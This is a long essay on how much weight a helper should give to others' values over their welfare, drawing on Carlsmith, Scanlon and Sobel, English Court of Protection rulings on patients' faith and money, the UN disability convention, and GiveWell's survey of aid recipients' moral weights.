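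She could instead count an agent's preferences only in outcomes where the agent exists. Then she might build Clippy for Clippy's sake, even though Clippy would wish she had used the steel for paperclips. She might also have reason to fill the universe with tiny agents whose only desire is that two and two make four. Counting only frustrated preferences avoids that result, but it makes an empty universe better than a utopia in which one person gets a paper cut.

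The problem Carlsmith finds decisive concerns agents that do exist. If so many paperclip maximizers lived in distant star systems that their preferences outweighed everyone else's, a helper who could be saving lives would have to build paperclip factories instead, even though the maximizers and the people of Earth would never meet. If a machine somewhere kept producing AI systems with randomly chosen goals, the helper would spend her life rearranging the world at random.

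The last case involves sadists scattered across the universe who want there to be suffering in a patch of desert they will never see. If there are enough of them, the total favours the cruelty, as it did with Chang's bigots. A hedonist had to count the bigots' pleasure in the persecution, but the sadists never find out what happens, so a hedonist counts only the victim's pain and has no reason to torture anyone. The theory that looked more respectful of people gives a much worse answer here than hedonism does.

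A helper could refuse to count the sadists, as Harsanyi would, but Carlsmith asks who decided that their wishes don't matter. He also compares them with a crowd of paperclip maximizers that want a patch of desert turned into paperclips, while a single conservationist wants it left as sand. The table of preferences can have the same numbers in this case as in the torture case, so it doesn't show the suffering, which Carlsmith thinks makes a difference.

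So he accepts, without enthusiasm, that a helper must work partly from her own idea of a good life. She shouldn't force it on people who don't want it, and she may give more help to those who do. He would still help people largely on their own terms, and would err on the side of giving Billy the Xbox. Most people alive today want roughly what this helper can offer, such as food and cures for diseases. That is somewhat reassuring, but less so when someone cares most about a temple or a forest.

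### Giving other people's values some weight

Three years later, Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) made a more definite case for helping people on their own terms. It argues that decent people give the values of others "some sort of intrinsic weight". Carlsmith borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a man finds himself in an alien civilization and is strong enough to kill everyone there. Carlsmith thinks the aliens' wish not to die is in itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons could outweigh it. In his view, we should also be willing to help such beings in ways they would choose, when this requires little of us. He still rejects the view that only preferences matter, because of the problems raised by possible people, paperclip maximizers and sadists.

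He doesn't say how large the weight should be, but its size can change the decision in the forest example. Clearing the forest scored 12 for welfare and keeping it scored 10. If a third party gives half weight to the value that the two people place on the forest, that value must be more than 4 to justify keeping the forest. If the weight is one tenth, the value must be more than 20.

Writers on AI risk usually fear that a paperclip maximizer would kill everyone and use their atoms for paperclips. Carlsmith points out that an agent that wanted only to maximize pleasure would have a similar motive, since human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. So an agent needs more than a better goal to be nice. It also has to treat those with other goals differently from how a paperclip maximizer would.

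He also imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, and they spend their own money filling their garages and warehouses with boxes of paperclips. He calls wishes about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs "meddling preferences". Wanting to stop this hobby would be one, as would wanting a neighbour to give up stamp collecting or Mormonism. He adds that many theories of what makes the world good are meddling in the same way, because they rank outcomes by how much welfare or beauty there is everywhere, including in other people's homes. If a man would get more pleasure from Mozart than from the trashy television he watches while drunk, a powerful enough agent who cared only about total pleasure would have a reason to interfere.

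The idea of a protected space also adds what the table of preferences lacked. The victim in the desert has a special say over her own body, and the sadists don't gain any of it by outnumbering her. This doesn't imply that anyone has the same kind of say over the sand. Carlsmith doesn't think the protection covers everything a person does at home. Nobody may torture a child in their living room, and outsiders may step in to stop it. He notes that intervention is often justified because it stops someone from violating another person's boundaries.

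This approach treats values about the world differently, depending largely on who owns what. If I want a public forest to stand, I am not meddling in anyone's private business, but perhaps I am if the forest belongs to my neighbour, even if I love the trees in just the same way. Carlsmith admits that he has no settled theory of property, and he doesn't know whether it would be fair to tax rich paperclip-lovers to benefit poor staple-lovers.

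He also doubts that respect for boundaries is enough for a good future. If the paperclip-lovers lawfully came to control nearly all the resources within reach and turned distant galaxies into paperclips, he would consider it a catastrophic waste, but not the same kind of wrong as murder, and he doesn't think it would justify the same use of force.

His view of agents without consciousness has changed, or at least his emphasis has. In 2021 he lost sympathy with Clippy once he imagined it without consciousness. In 2024 he was unusually open to tolerating and respecting sophisticated agents that may not be sentient, though he was quite uncertain. He suspected that our concept of consciousness is too shaky to use in deciding who gets basic respect, and thought that some reasons for cooperating with others don't depend on whether they are conscious.

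### The man who would go hungry for a monument

If other people's values get some weight, that weight may not depend simply on how much they care. In *Preference and urgency*, the American moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) gave the example of a man who is willing to go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. The man evidently cares more about the monument than about eating well, but Scanlon denies that this gives him as strong a claim to other people's help with the monument as he would have to their help in getting enough to eat.

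Scanlon is talking about what others owe the man. He doesn't say that the man has chosen badly, or that food matters more to him than he realizes. Suppose I have enough money to buy either food for a hungry woman or stone for the man's monument, and he wants the stone more than she wants the food. If only the strength of desire counts, I should buy the stone. Most people would say I should buy the food, even if they were certain that his desire was stronger.

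Scanlon calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it relies only on their preferences, and objective otherwise. He thinks we appear to use objective standards, but concedes that the reasons for doing so "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning would be circular if, for example, we said that people are owed food because it is urgent, and then said that food is more urgent than a monument because it is the sort of thing people are owed.

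Two decades later, Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, gave a fuller account of why the standards differ. He denies that the same notion of well-being guides a person's own choices, determines what a friend or parent should promote on her behalf, and measures her interests in moral argument, though people often assume that one notion does all three. John Rawls's theory of justice, for example, compares people's shares of things like income and liberties. Two people could have equal shares even if one had a much happier life, because the measure covers only what, according to the theory, social institutions have a responsibility to provide.

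On this view, a friend and a welfare office could reasonably treat the monument builder differently. The office may owe him a decent diet but no stone for his monument. A friend could spend a weekend helping him carry stone without being mistaken about what he is owed, because she is not settling anyone's claims.

Scanlon raises another problem for the view that preferences count as such. He thinks that a desire hardly ever gives a person a reason to act, and that the reason usually lies in whatever makes the thing seem worth wanting. Joe, for instance, presumably wants a utopia because he thinks it would be good, not because he wants one of his desires satisfied. A helper who agrees with him already has that reason, and one who disagrees may wonder what his wanting it adds. The best answer is probably the one behind Carlsmith's remarks about niceness, that she would be acting out of respect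 for Joe, treating him as she would hope someone with different values would treat her. That explains why she should give his preference some weight, but it doesn't show that the weight should grow with the strength of his desire.

Sobel notes, however, that some things would do a great deal for a person's welfare without putting others under much obligation to provide them, so the monument example should not be read as a defence of aiming at welfare. Climbing a mountain might improve a man's life more than a better diet would, yet society has a stronger duty to see that he is fed. Sobel cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thinks that my headache gives everyone a reason to want it to end, but that my desire to climb Kilimanjaro may give others no reason to want me to reach the top. These examples favour attending to basic needs, which is a narrower aim than promoting welfare.

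### Spending a fair share on what one values

Sobel's reply to Scanlon grants much of what he says, but separates how much help a person should get from what the help should be used for. Philosophers have given two reasons for not letting preferences determine people's claims to help. People have few urgent needs, but they want so many things that helping them on that basis would never end. It would also be unfair for those who develop expensive tastes to get more than those who don't. Both reasons are about the size of a person's share. If the size is already fixed, neither is a reason to stop her from choosing how to use her share.

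For example, a charity might set aside £100 each for the monument builder and the hungry woman. He can spend his on stone, and she is no worse off than if he had bought groceries. The strength of his devotion affects how he spends the money but not how much he receives.

This redescription handles Bob and Sally's case well. Each starts with five units of pleasure. Bob can keep his five or give them up, which leaves him with none and Sally with nine, a gain of four for her. If a fraction *s* of his concern goes to Sally, he will give up his share when 4*s* is more than 5(1 − *s*), that is, when *s* is more than five-ninths, the same threshold as before. Sally ends up with nine units, as they both wish, and she gets them as a gift from Bob, not because she had a stronger claim than he did.

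Fixed shares also remove the penalty on altruists that worried Sobel in the cake case. Desdemona and Iago each get half the cake. She may give him some of hers, but the divider doesn't give her less for caring about fairness.

Equal shares protect a group less well when it is heavily outnumbered. If a world contains 990 paperclip maximizers and ten human beings, equal shares guarantee the human beings 1% of it, while adding up everyone's preferences might leave them with less. But a rule for dividing resources can't determine whether paperclip maximizers should get shares at all.

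The reply also leaves open how large a share should be, and Scanlon's standard seems hardest to avoid on this question. Suppose the charity gives the man £100 because he is hungry, and he spends it on stone and comes back a week later, still hungry. Paying him again would in effect fund the monument, but refusing would leave him without food because of how much he loves his god.

Sobel discusses a related objection from Sen. Even if an idealist is ready to sacrifice his well-being completely for a cause, it isn't acceptable for others to ignore his well-being so long as the cause is safe. Sobel calls this a powerful objection to letting people decide which of their concerns should count, and suggests an amendment. Perhaps a person's basic needs always give him a claim on others, whatever he says, but he decides which of his other concerns count. Sobel thinks it is fine if an idealist who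 asks for help with a rain forest gets no help in finding great coffee, even though the coffee would make his life go better. Food, however, is a basic need, so under this amendment the charity should feed the monument builder each time he comes back hungry, and let him put only the rest of what he is due towards the monument. That gives Scanlon much of what he wanted, since the man's willingness to go without food no longer cancels his claim to it.

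The amendment is harder to apply when someone asks for little because she has been taught to expect little. Sobel is thinking of people whose society treats them as second-class, or as existing mainly to look after others. He would question whether their preferences are really their own, and so whether a helper should take their word for what counts. But a woman who puts her health last because she was brought up to do so may ask for the same thing as a woman who does it out of considered religious devotion, and a helper who wants to respect the second woman needs a way to tell them apart.

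## Deciding for a patient whose faith conflicts with medical benefit

English judges sometimes have to decide how much a patient's religious devotion should count when following it will probably kill them. The Court of Protection makes decisions for adults in England and Wales who can't make their own, and it can authorise surgeons to operate on someone who objects. It must act in the person's "best interests", and in assessing these its judges give weight to values that have little to do with the person's own welfare.

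### The best interests test

A court can decide on a patient's treatment according to his best interests only if he lacks the capacity to decide for himself. As Mr Justice Peter Jackson (2015) explains in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, an adult with capacity may refuse any medical treatment, however unwise the refusal, and doctors who go ahead anyway commit a criminal assault. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice.

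Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out how to determine a person's best interests but does not define them. The decision-maker, who may be a judge, doctor or relative, must consider all the relevant circumstances, involve the person as far as practicable, and take account of carers' views. If the treatment would keep the person alive, nobody may decide against it out of a wish that the person should die. Subsection (6) also requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's decision if they had capacity, and anything else the person would be likely to consider.

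The older law partly explains subsection (6). Mr Justice Morgan (2010) reviews that law in *G (TJ)*, a case about a mother's money. Judges dealing with a patient's property used to imagine that the patient had a brief lucid interval, and then do what he would reasonably have done in it. Lawyers call this substituted judgment. Medical cases used a best interests test instead. The Act adopted best interests for every kind of decision, but the Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, thought the test could include a strong element of substituted judgment.

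According to the official explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the test is still objective, and no factor has priority over the others. The notes give religious beliefs as an obvious example of what subsection (6) covers, and mention that people often consider family obligations when deciding how to spend their money. So a decision-maker who considered only health and comfort would be breaking the law.

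The Act doesn't specify how much weight a person's wishes should get, and Morgan quotes three judges who differed about this. Judge Marshall asked why anyone would find out a person's wishes if not to try to fulfil them. She thought there was effectively a presumption in favour of a wish that was reasonable and affordable. Mr Justice Lewison agreed that wishes should have great weight but preferred not to speak of presumptions. Mr Justice Munby thought the weight depended on the case, particularly on how close the person was to having capacity and how strong and consistent the wishes were.

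### Mr B's foot

Mr B was 73 and had lived with paranoid schizophrenia since his mid-twenties. For many years he had heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, who he said had stopped him from thieving. He belonged to no religion ("I'm not fussy", he told Jackson), but he said Mary wanted him to be a Catholic. He also had diabetes, which had reduced the feeling in his feet, and he developed a foot ulcer that would not heal. He resisted diabetes medication and antibiotics. By September 2015 his foot was putrefying and the infection had reached the bone.

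The hospital trust asked the court for permission to amputate. A consultant surgeon said that nothing else would work and that he expected Mr B to die of infection within days, or a week or two at most. Another doctor's "very approximate guess" was that Mr B might live for about three years if the operation succeeded. The surgeon had seen similar patients come to terms with losing a limb. A psychiatrist's report supported the operation by a very fine margin, but he then told the court that he didn't know where the balance lay.

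Jackson found that Mr B lacked capacity. Mr B obeyed the voices he heard about medication ("If the Lord says it's no, it's no"), and he had told a representative that the Lord did not want his leg taken off. He also believed that the leg would get better with proper care if the hospital let him use it, and he refused to discuss the options. Jackson relied on this mistake about the leg as much as on the voices. Jackson thought that a religious reason for refusing treatment does not in itself suggest a lack of capacity.

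The trust argued that Mr B's wishes and beliefs deserved very little weight because they were closely connected with his illness. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, gave them more weight but also narrowly favoured surgery. Both accepted that a person with full capacity could reasonably refuse it.

Jackson rejected the trust's argument. He wrote that incapacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights, and that it would be wrong to discount someone's point of view automatically because of it. A capable 20-year-old who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds always prevails, so he thought it could not be right for an incapable old man with schizophrenia always to lose. He accepted that delusions can sometimes justify giving a person's wishes less weight. But Mr B had held his beliefs for so long that Jackson compared imagining him without them to imagining "an unmusical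 Mozart".

Before deciding, Jackson spent more than an hour with Mr B in his hospital room. "I'm not afraid of dying, I know where I'm going", Mr B told him. Mr B said the angels had told him he was going to heaven, which would be "a better life than this". He did not want to go into a nursing home, where his partner had died.

In favour of the operation, Jackson noted that Mr B's death was avoidable, that his life before he went into hospital had contained some pleasures, and that he might adapt afterwards. Against it, he noted that Mr B had opposed amputation for about a year. Doctors would have to sedate him to overcome his resistance, and again afterwards for his outrage and distress. The missing foot would continually remind him that his wishes had not been respected, and he would believe that the surgeons had acted against the Lord's wishes. He would never live in a home of his own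 again, and recovery might take up much of the time he had left.

Jackson concluded that an enforced amputation was clearly not in Mr B's best interests. "There is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them", he wrote. He dismissed the application, so the doctors could not lawfully operate while Mr B objected. They could have operated if he had changed his mind in time.

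Most of the points against surgery were about how Mr B's remaining life would go for him, and even heaven, if he was right about it, would be a benefit to him. A judge who cared only about his welfare might have reached the same decision. His faith made a difference mainly because Jackson refused to treat it as a symptom, and so gave full weight to Mr B's opposition to surgery. Such opposition doesn't always succeed. Mental Health Law Online's *Surrey And Sussex Healthcare NHS Trust v Ms AB* (2015) records that earlier the same year the court authorised an above-knee amputation for another patient without capacity, using sedation and reasonable restraint where necessary.

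### LM's refusal of blood

The year before, Jackson (2014) had decided *Newcastle Upon Tyne Hospitals Foundation Trust v LM*, a case in which treatment was much less burdensome. LM was a 63-year-old woman with a history of depression and paranoid schizophrenia. She had been a Jehovah's Witness since at least the 1970s, and the faith opposes blood transfusion. In February 2014 doctors found that she was bleeding from a large ulcer. She told two of them she was adamant that she would not accept blood products. The next day her condition deteriorated so far that they had to sedate and ventilate her.

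When the hospital went to court, its doctors thought LM might not survive another day without a transfusion and might die even with one. An elder of her congregation who had known her since 1975 said she had taught others the faith's opposition to transfusion and would have been distraught at the prospect of receiving one. Jackson declared it lawful to withhold blood. LM died eight days later, a few hours before he was due to hand down his written judgment.

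He decided the case mainly on the ground that LM had capacity when she refused and had meant her refusal to cover what happened next, so the question of her best interests did not arise. If it had, he would have held that a transfusion was not in her best interests, because her wishes and long-standing beliefs "carried determinative weight" on this issue. He added that the transfusion might not have saved her.

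The alternative ground wasn't needed for the decision, but it is closer to the forest example than Mr B's case is. LM was unconscious, so there was no fight with an unwilling patient to weigh against her survival. But she might have suffered greatly if she had woken and learned what the doctors had done, so concern for her welfare could explain part of this result too.

### Payments that Mrs G would never know about

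No such explanation is available in *G (TJ)*. Mrs G had lost capacity, and her family wanted the person managing her money to go on supporting her adult daughter, C, with payments of £3,300 a month (Mental Health Law Online, *Re G (TJ)*). Nobody opposed this, but Morgan asked the lawyers to explain how giving away Mrs G's money could be in her best interests, since she would never know about the payments and so could not take pleasure in them.

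Morgan answered that "interests" in the Act covers more than self-interest. The Act allows the court to make gifts, settlements and wills on a person's behalf, and he thought it unlikely that Parliament meant to permit gifts only when they would please the giver. The values that subsection (6) requires the court to consider can include concern for others, as the Law Commission had expected. He also relied on an earlier case about a man in a persistent vegetative state, in which a judge held that a person can have an interest in things he does not consciously experience.

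Morgan looked for benefits to Mrs G herself and found little. The payments might save some inheritance tax, but he gave this limited weight. In an earlier case, Lewison had suggested that many people have an interest in being remembered for having done the right thing. Morgan gave this no weight, mainly because the court, not Mrs G, was making the decision. He also doubted that her son would agree it was the right thing.

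The only remaining consideration was that Mrs G would have wanted C to have the money. She had known that her husband supported C from time to time, and her own will provided for both children. Morgan held that, with nothing weighing against it, respect for what she would have wanted "will define what is in her best interests".

Morgan acknowledged that he had heard no opposing argument, so the ruling is less well tested than it might be. But it is clear about what a decision-maker acting for one person may consider. C's welfare mattered to the decision about the payments only because her mother cared about her. Carlsmith's helper faced the same choice, between benefiting Joe and benefiting the future people he cared about.

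The law treats the gift as part of Mrs G's "interests", which brings it close to the inclusive account of welfare and that account's difficulty with self-sacrifice. In practice, the court avoided the worst of this difficulty by considering her own needs separately. The payments had to come from money that, on a cautious estimate, she would not need for the rest of her life, and a court could change the order if her circumstances changed. This is much like the exception for basic needs that Sobel suggested.

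### The United Nations standard

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives a rival answer, requiring states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts* describes legal capacity as the ability to hold rights and to exercise them, for example by making a contract or refusing treatment. Mental capacity, by contrast, is a person's skill at making decisions.

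In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interprets Article 12 to mean that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away a person's legal capacity. On this reading, Mr B's inability to weigh medical evidence did not justify the court deciding for him. States should instead provide support, such as a trusted helper, clearer information, or a chance to plan ahead. If nobody can determine what a person wants even after significant efforts, the decision should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's best interests. The committee also wants people protected from undue influence, but this protection must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

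The committee wants states to abolish "substitute decision-making", which it first defined by three features joined by "and": someone removes a person's legal capacity, someone other than that person can appoint a decision-maker against the person's will, and the decision-maker follows the person's objective best interests. A state could have argued that this definition didn't cover a guardian who had to follow the person's own wishes. A correction by the United Nations (2018) changed the "and" to "or", so any one of the features now seems to be enough.

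All three judgments would probably have come out the same way under this standard. Mr B and LM had refused, and the best interpretation of Mrs G's wishes was that she would support her daughter. But an operation under restraint, like the one the court authorised for Ms AB, would be much harder to justify.

### When a person's wishes conflict

The main objection to the UN standard is that it may leave people unprotected when they are too ill to want what they otherwise care about. *Supported Decision Making in the Prevention of Compulsory Interventions* describes patients with severe depression who wanted to stay alive and well before they became ill, but now feel unworthy of treatment and want to go home and be left alone. If doctors follow a patient's present wish, she may die of an illness from which most people recover, but to follow her earlier wish they must keep her in hospital against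 her will.

Support can sometimes remove the conflict. A patient who hears that most people with depression recover might accept treatment at home from a crisis team. If she still refuses, though, the phrase "will and preferences" doesn't indicate which wish to follow. The same article describes her present wish to leave as her will and her earlier wish to live as her preferences. Szmukler, whom *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* discusses, uses the words the other way round. For him, preferences are what a person says she wants now, and her will rests on deeply held, fairly stable values. *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* criticises the committee for never explaining precisely what it means.

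Defenders of a milder version of the standard argue that it still allows treatment without consent. *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections* proposes asking what the person's will and preferences are, and whether the decision is consistent with them. Outside an emergency, doctors could treat someone without consent only if she was not acting independently and was suffering significant harm, and every effort at support had failed. They could then justify keeping the depressed patient in hospital by what she herself cares about. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* argues that instructions people give in advance should be able to override what they want later, which would give doctors better evidence of a patient's values.

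This seems a good reply to the objection, but it gives up part of the committee's position. Somebody must still decide not to follow the patient's present refusal, and a doctor keen to treat her may persuade himself that treatment fits her deeper values. Other UN bodies, including the Human Rights Committee, have also disagreed with the call to abolish substitute decision-making.

This view makes Mr B's case easier than it was for the lawyers who argued it. His refusal fitted beliefs he had held for decades, and he had never wanted the operation. The depressed patient's refusal conflicts with what she wanted before she fell ill. Comparing a refusal with the rest of the person's life would also help in the case of the woman who puts her health last, but only if she once wanted something different. If she has been taught since childhood to expect little, her wishes may always have been the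 same, and the comparison would then show no conflict.

Some writers distrust the best-interests standard for a different reason. *Held but not healed*, published in 2026, argues that clinicians present their judgments of best interests as objective even though institutional priorities and fear of risk have shaped them. Mr B's case gives this some support, since the trust and his own representative both favoured surgery but thought a capable person could reasonably refuse it. By contrast, *Insanity, Disability and Responsibility* warns that too much emphasis on a general right to decide can sacrifice the interests of people who commit crimes in a profoundly altered state of mind.

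### The 2026 ruling on consent

The UK Supreme Court made a related change in 2026. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* (2026) reports the court's ruling that people who lack the capacity to decide where they live may still be able to give valid consent to their care arrangements by showing, through words or conduct, that they are content. If they do, the arrangements may not count as a deprivation of liberty, even if carers supervise them constantly and they are not free to leave.

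This gives legal effect to the wishes of people without capacity, as the critics of best interests wanted, but it may also reduce their protection. Under the old test, such residents usually qualified for independent reviews and advocates. The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…for disabled people’* reports that the charities Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society called the ruling the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation. The worry seems justified for residents who have learned not to complain, because they may look content even when their care is poor.

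The best interests test remains in force. The government has promised more guidance on the ruling but announced no new legislation in response, according to Mondaq's *The Government’s AGNI Response* (2026). It had already said in October 2025 that it would consult in 2026 on a separate set of safeguards for people who cannot consent to their care, as a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2025) confirms. The Isle of Man, which makes its own laws, is keeping best interests in a new capacity act that takes effect in stages from April 2027, according to the Isle of Man Government's *Draft Code of Practice sets out rights and protections* (2026).

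### The patient's own body and money

Parliament kept the word "interests", but once judges had to consider what a person believed and cared about, they could not limit the word to her own benefit. They have considered values beyond that benefit only in decisions about the person's own body, care and property. A court could rely on Mr B's faith to stop a surgeon from removing his foot, but his faith gave him no say over how the hospital treated anyone else, and he could not have used it to demand something the hospital did not offer. Jackson says even a capable patient's views are decisive only about treatment that is on offer. A court could respect the devotion of Scanlon's monument builder in this way without making anyone else pay for the monument.

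Dworkin's objection therefore has little force here. Mrs G favoured her daughter over strangers, but she spent her own money, and no official gave C a larger share of public resources because her mother loved her.

The court made sure Mrs G's generosity left enough money for her basic care needs, yet it let Mr B refuse treatment he needed to survive. This is probably because the court could protect Mrs G without forcing anything on her, whereas to save Mr B, doctors would have had to sedate him and cut off part of his body while he believed that God forbade it.

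## Asking aid recipients what they value for their communities

The Court of Protection decides about one person at a time and can usually learn something about what that person values, whereas aid funders decide for many thousands of people they will never meet. One such funder is GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends where donors should give. In 2019 it paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask people in extreme poverty how GiveWell should choose between saving lives and raising incomes. The answers affect how GiveWell directs funding, and IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that GiveWell directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024.

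### Moral weights

GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) gives the example of a donor with $3,000, who could roughly double the annual consumption of three very poor households or prevent one death from malaria. Anyone who gives to one charity and not the other implicitly compares the value of these outcomes. GiveWell makes the comparison by giving each outcome a number called a moral weight. Doubling one person's consumption for a year has a weight of 1. If each household has five members, the cash helps 15 people and has a total weight of 15, so preventing the death is better if its weight is more than 15.

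Until 2019, GiveWell used the median of the weights its employees submitted. Some employees built models that accounted for life expectancy, the grief a death causes, and what people of different ages contribute economically. In August 2019, the staff weights were 48 for preventing the death of a child under five and 85 for preventing the death of anyone older.

Valuing older people more was unusual. GiveWell (2017) had found that most other analyses valued preventing a child's death one to two times as much as preventing an adult's. GiveWell (2020) later acknowledged that the staff had no special ability to make these judgments. They also had limited insight into the lives of the people affected, and the weights could change a lot when somebody joined or left the staff.

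There was little research to use instead. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found only 26 suitable studies from low- and middle-income countries, none of them from a low-income country.

### The 2019 survey

IDinsight spent 2018 testing methods in Kenya and found that people's answers depended heavily on how it framed the questions. GiveWell gave $474,374 for the full survey, though it warned in *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* that this survey might not be very reliable either.

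Between May and September 2019, Redfern and colleagues surveyed 1,820 poor people in Migori and Kilifi in Kenya and in Karaga and Jirapa in Ghana. They chose these four regions because all had high poverty and child mortality and because they differed in religion and geography. Within each region, they picked villages and urban communities at random. Local leaders ranked the households by wealth, and the team checked the ranking with a standard poverty index. The team then chose at random whether to interview a man or a woman in each household. The respondents lived on an average of $329 a year, and 56% could not read and write. They were similar to the people GiveWell's charities serve, but not representative of Kenya or Ghana as a whole.

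The survey measured people's values in two ways, and the answers differed.

### Paying to reduce the risk of death

For the first measure, surveyors asked people to imagine a new disease in their village that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over the next ten years. They then asked the most each person would pay for a medicine that reduced the risk to 15 in 1,000. (Some Kenyans heard about a vaccine instead.) Because few respondents had much money to hand, the surveyors also asked what they would pay in small instalments over the ten years. They repeated these questions for a medicine that reduced the risk to 10 in 1,000. Parents and other carers answered for a randomly chosen child as well as for themselves.

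Economists turn such answers into a "value of a statistical life". On average, Redfern and colleagues found, people would pay $393 to reduce their own risk by 5 in 1,000. If 200 people each pay that, they have spent about $78,600 between them and can expect one fewer death. So the value of a statistical life is about $78,600. (These dollars are adjusted for purchasing power, because money buys more in Kenya and Ghana than in the United States. In ordinary dollars the figures are less than half as large.)

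The study's estimates of the value of a life range from $66,795 to $90,453, depending on which of two medicines people heard about first. Those who heard about the weaker one first would pay $452 for it, which gives the higher estimate. Those who heard about the stronger one first would pay $668 for it, which gives the lower. This shows a weakness in the method, since the stronger medicine prevents twice as many deaths but people would pay only about one and a half times as much for it. In an earlier pilot, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only about doubled what people would pay. GiveWell points out that a survey about much larger reductions in risk would probably have found a much lower value of life.

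Small probabilities are hard to think about, and the main estimates use only the 63% of respondents who passed tests of basic understanding. GiveWell reports that 34% of respondents could say at the first attempt whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the greater risk. Redfern and colleagues give 84% for that question and 34% for another, so one of the two sources probably swapped the figures. But people in rich countries make similar mistakes, and governments there still use the method.

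### Choosing for the community

For the second measure, respondents imagined choosing between programmes for their community, without paying anything themselves. In one sample question, programme A saves six young children and gives $1,000 to each of five families, while programme B saves five children and gives $1,000 to each of ten families. Someone who chooses A gives up $5,000 in cash transfers to save one more child. The surveyors varied the numbers, and presented people who kept choosing the extra life with programmes offering 1,000 cash transfers and then 10,000, which comes to $10 million.

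The central estimate was that saving one child under five was worth as much as giving $1,000 to each of 91 families. The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 44, so the data are consistent with anything from about 5 families to nearly 180. The estimate was 14.5 families using only Kenyan answers and 201 using only Ghanaian answers.

Other questions set lives against lives. For example, a respondent might choose between saving 300 children under five and saving 500 people aged 19 to 40. Redfern and colleagues combined these answers with the ones about cash to give a value for each age group, in the same adjusted dollars as before:

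| Age | What people would pay for themselves or their child | What they chose for the community |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | $93,029 | $228,755 |
| 5 to 18 | $76,562 | $180,716 |
| Adults under 40 | $83,715 | $25,163 |
| Adults 40 and over | $71,744 | −$162,416 |

People valued a young child's life only slightly more than an adult's when spending their own money, but about nine times as much as a younger adult's when choosing for the community. Redfern and colleagues don't take the negative number at the bottom to mean that saving an older person makes things worse. Respondents chose the oldest group so rarely that the model had little data for estimating its value, and the researchers heard no argument that saving older people was bad. But one of the interviews in IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) comes close. Attah, a 52-year-old farmer in Ghana, thought the elderly were useful for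 looking after children but otherwise a burden, because "they take more than they provide".

### People who refused any amount of cash

About 38% of respondents always chose the programme that saved an extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million in cash transfers. Another 8% always chose the cash, and the remaining 54% switched at some point. The share who always chose to save the child was 24% in Kenya and 52% in Ghana.

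These refusals have a large effect on the average. Suppose there are 100 respondents in the same proportions as the survey. Eight always choose cash, so we count the value they place on a child's life as $0. Suppose also that the 54 who switch all do so at $30,000 (in the survey, about half of them switched at or below that figure). The average then depends almost entirely on how we treat the 38 who refuse. The last column divides the average by $286, IDinsight's figure for doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year, to give a moral weight.

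| How to treat the 38 | Average value of a child's life | Moral weight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | $26,129 | 91 |
| Cap them at $100,000 | $54,200 | 190 |
| Cap them at $1 million | $396,200 | 1,385 |
| Cap them at $10 million | $3,816,200 | 13,343 |

Even the last cap is too low, since these people turned down $10 million. If one of them really values a life above any sum of money, the average is infinite. Using the median would help here, because the middle respondent switches at $30,000, but not in Ghana, where more than half never switched and the middle respondent therefore has no switching point.

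Redfern and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to each person's first three choices and assumed that everyone had the same preferences. With this approach, the refusals raise the estimate without making it infinite. They concede that the assumption is unrealistic and consider the estimate less reliable because so many people never switched.

### What the refusals might mean

Some respondents refused to put a price on life. GiveWell quotes a woman in Migori who said that life "cannot be valued using cash", and others spoke of the sanctity of life or a religious duty to care for it. Psychologists would call this a sacred value, something a person refuses to trade for money. If the refusals express sacred values, it would be wrong to record them as any sum of money, even a very high one.

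Simple misunderstanding explains less, because the analysis covered only the 88% who passed two checks, one of which offered a programme that was better in every way. But people who understood the choice could still refuse any amount of cash without placing an enormous value on life, if they thought cash did little good. Redfern and colleagues found that this was the reason for some of the refusals. Patience, a 49-year-old Ghanaian whom IDinsight interviewed, expected families to waste the cash on alcohol and food. She said she would probably waste it herself and would rather have fertiliser.

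Respondents may also have worried about seeming callous. GiveWell notes that people in poor countries are often unwilling to pay much for preventive medicine, which seems to conflict with the survey results. But these people may not know how well the medicine works.

Some people may really think a child's life outweighs any gain in income. Attah always wanted to protect children, because they can't earn money or go to anyone for support. But he would rather give money to a poor family than save a sick adult in it, so he doesn't think this about every life. The view is also hard to maintain when the total sum is very large. If 10,000 very poor families each received $1,000, many would spend some of it on food and medicine, which would probably prevent more than one death. Someone who cared only about saving lives might therefore do better to choose the cash over saving one child.

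The 38% probably includes people of all these kinds, and nobody can tell from the choices alone how many there are of each.

### What people choose and how well their lives go

IDinsight also asked respondents to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. The average was 2.8. People with twice the consumption were 0.4 steps higher on average, and people with a health condition were 0.3 steps lower. Respondents mostly described the steps in terms of money and possessions. IDinsight concluded that, on this evidence alone, consumption matters more to people's well-being than their choices suggest.

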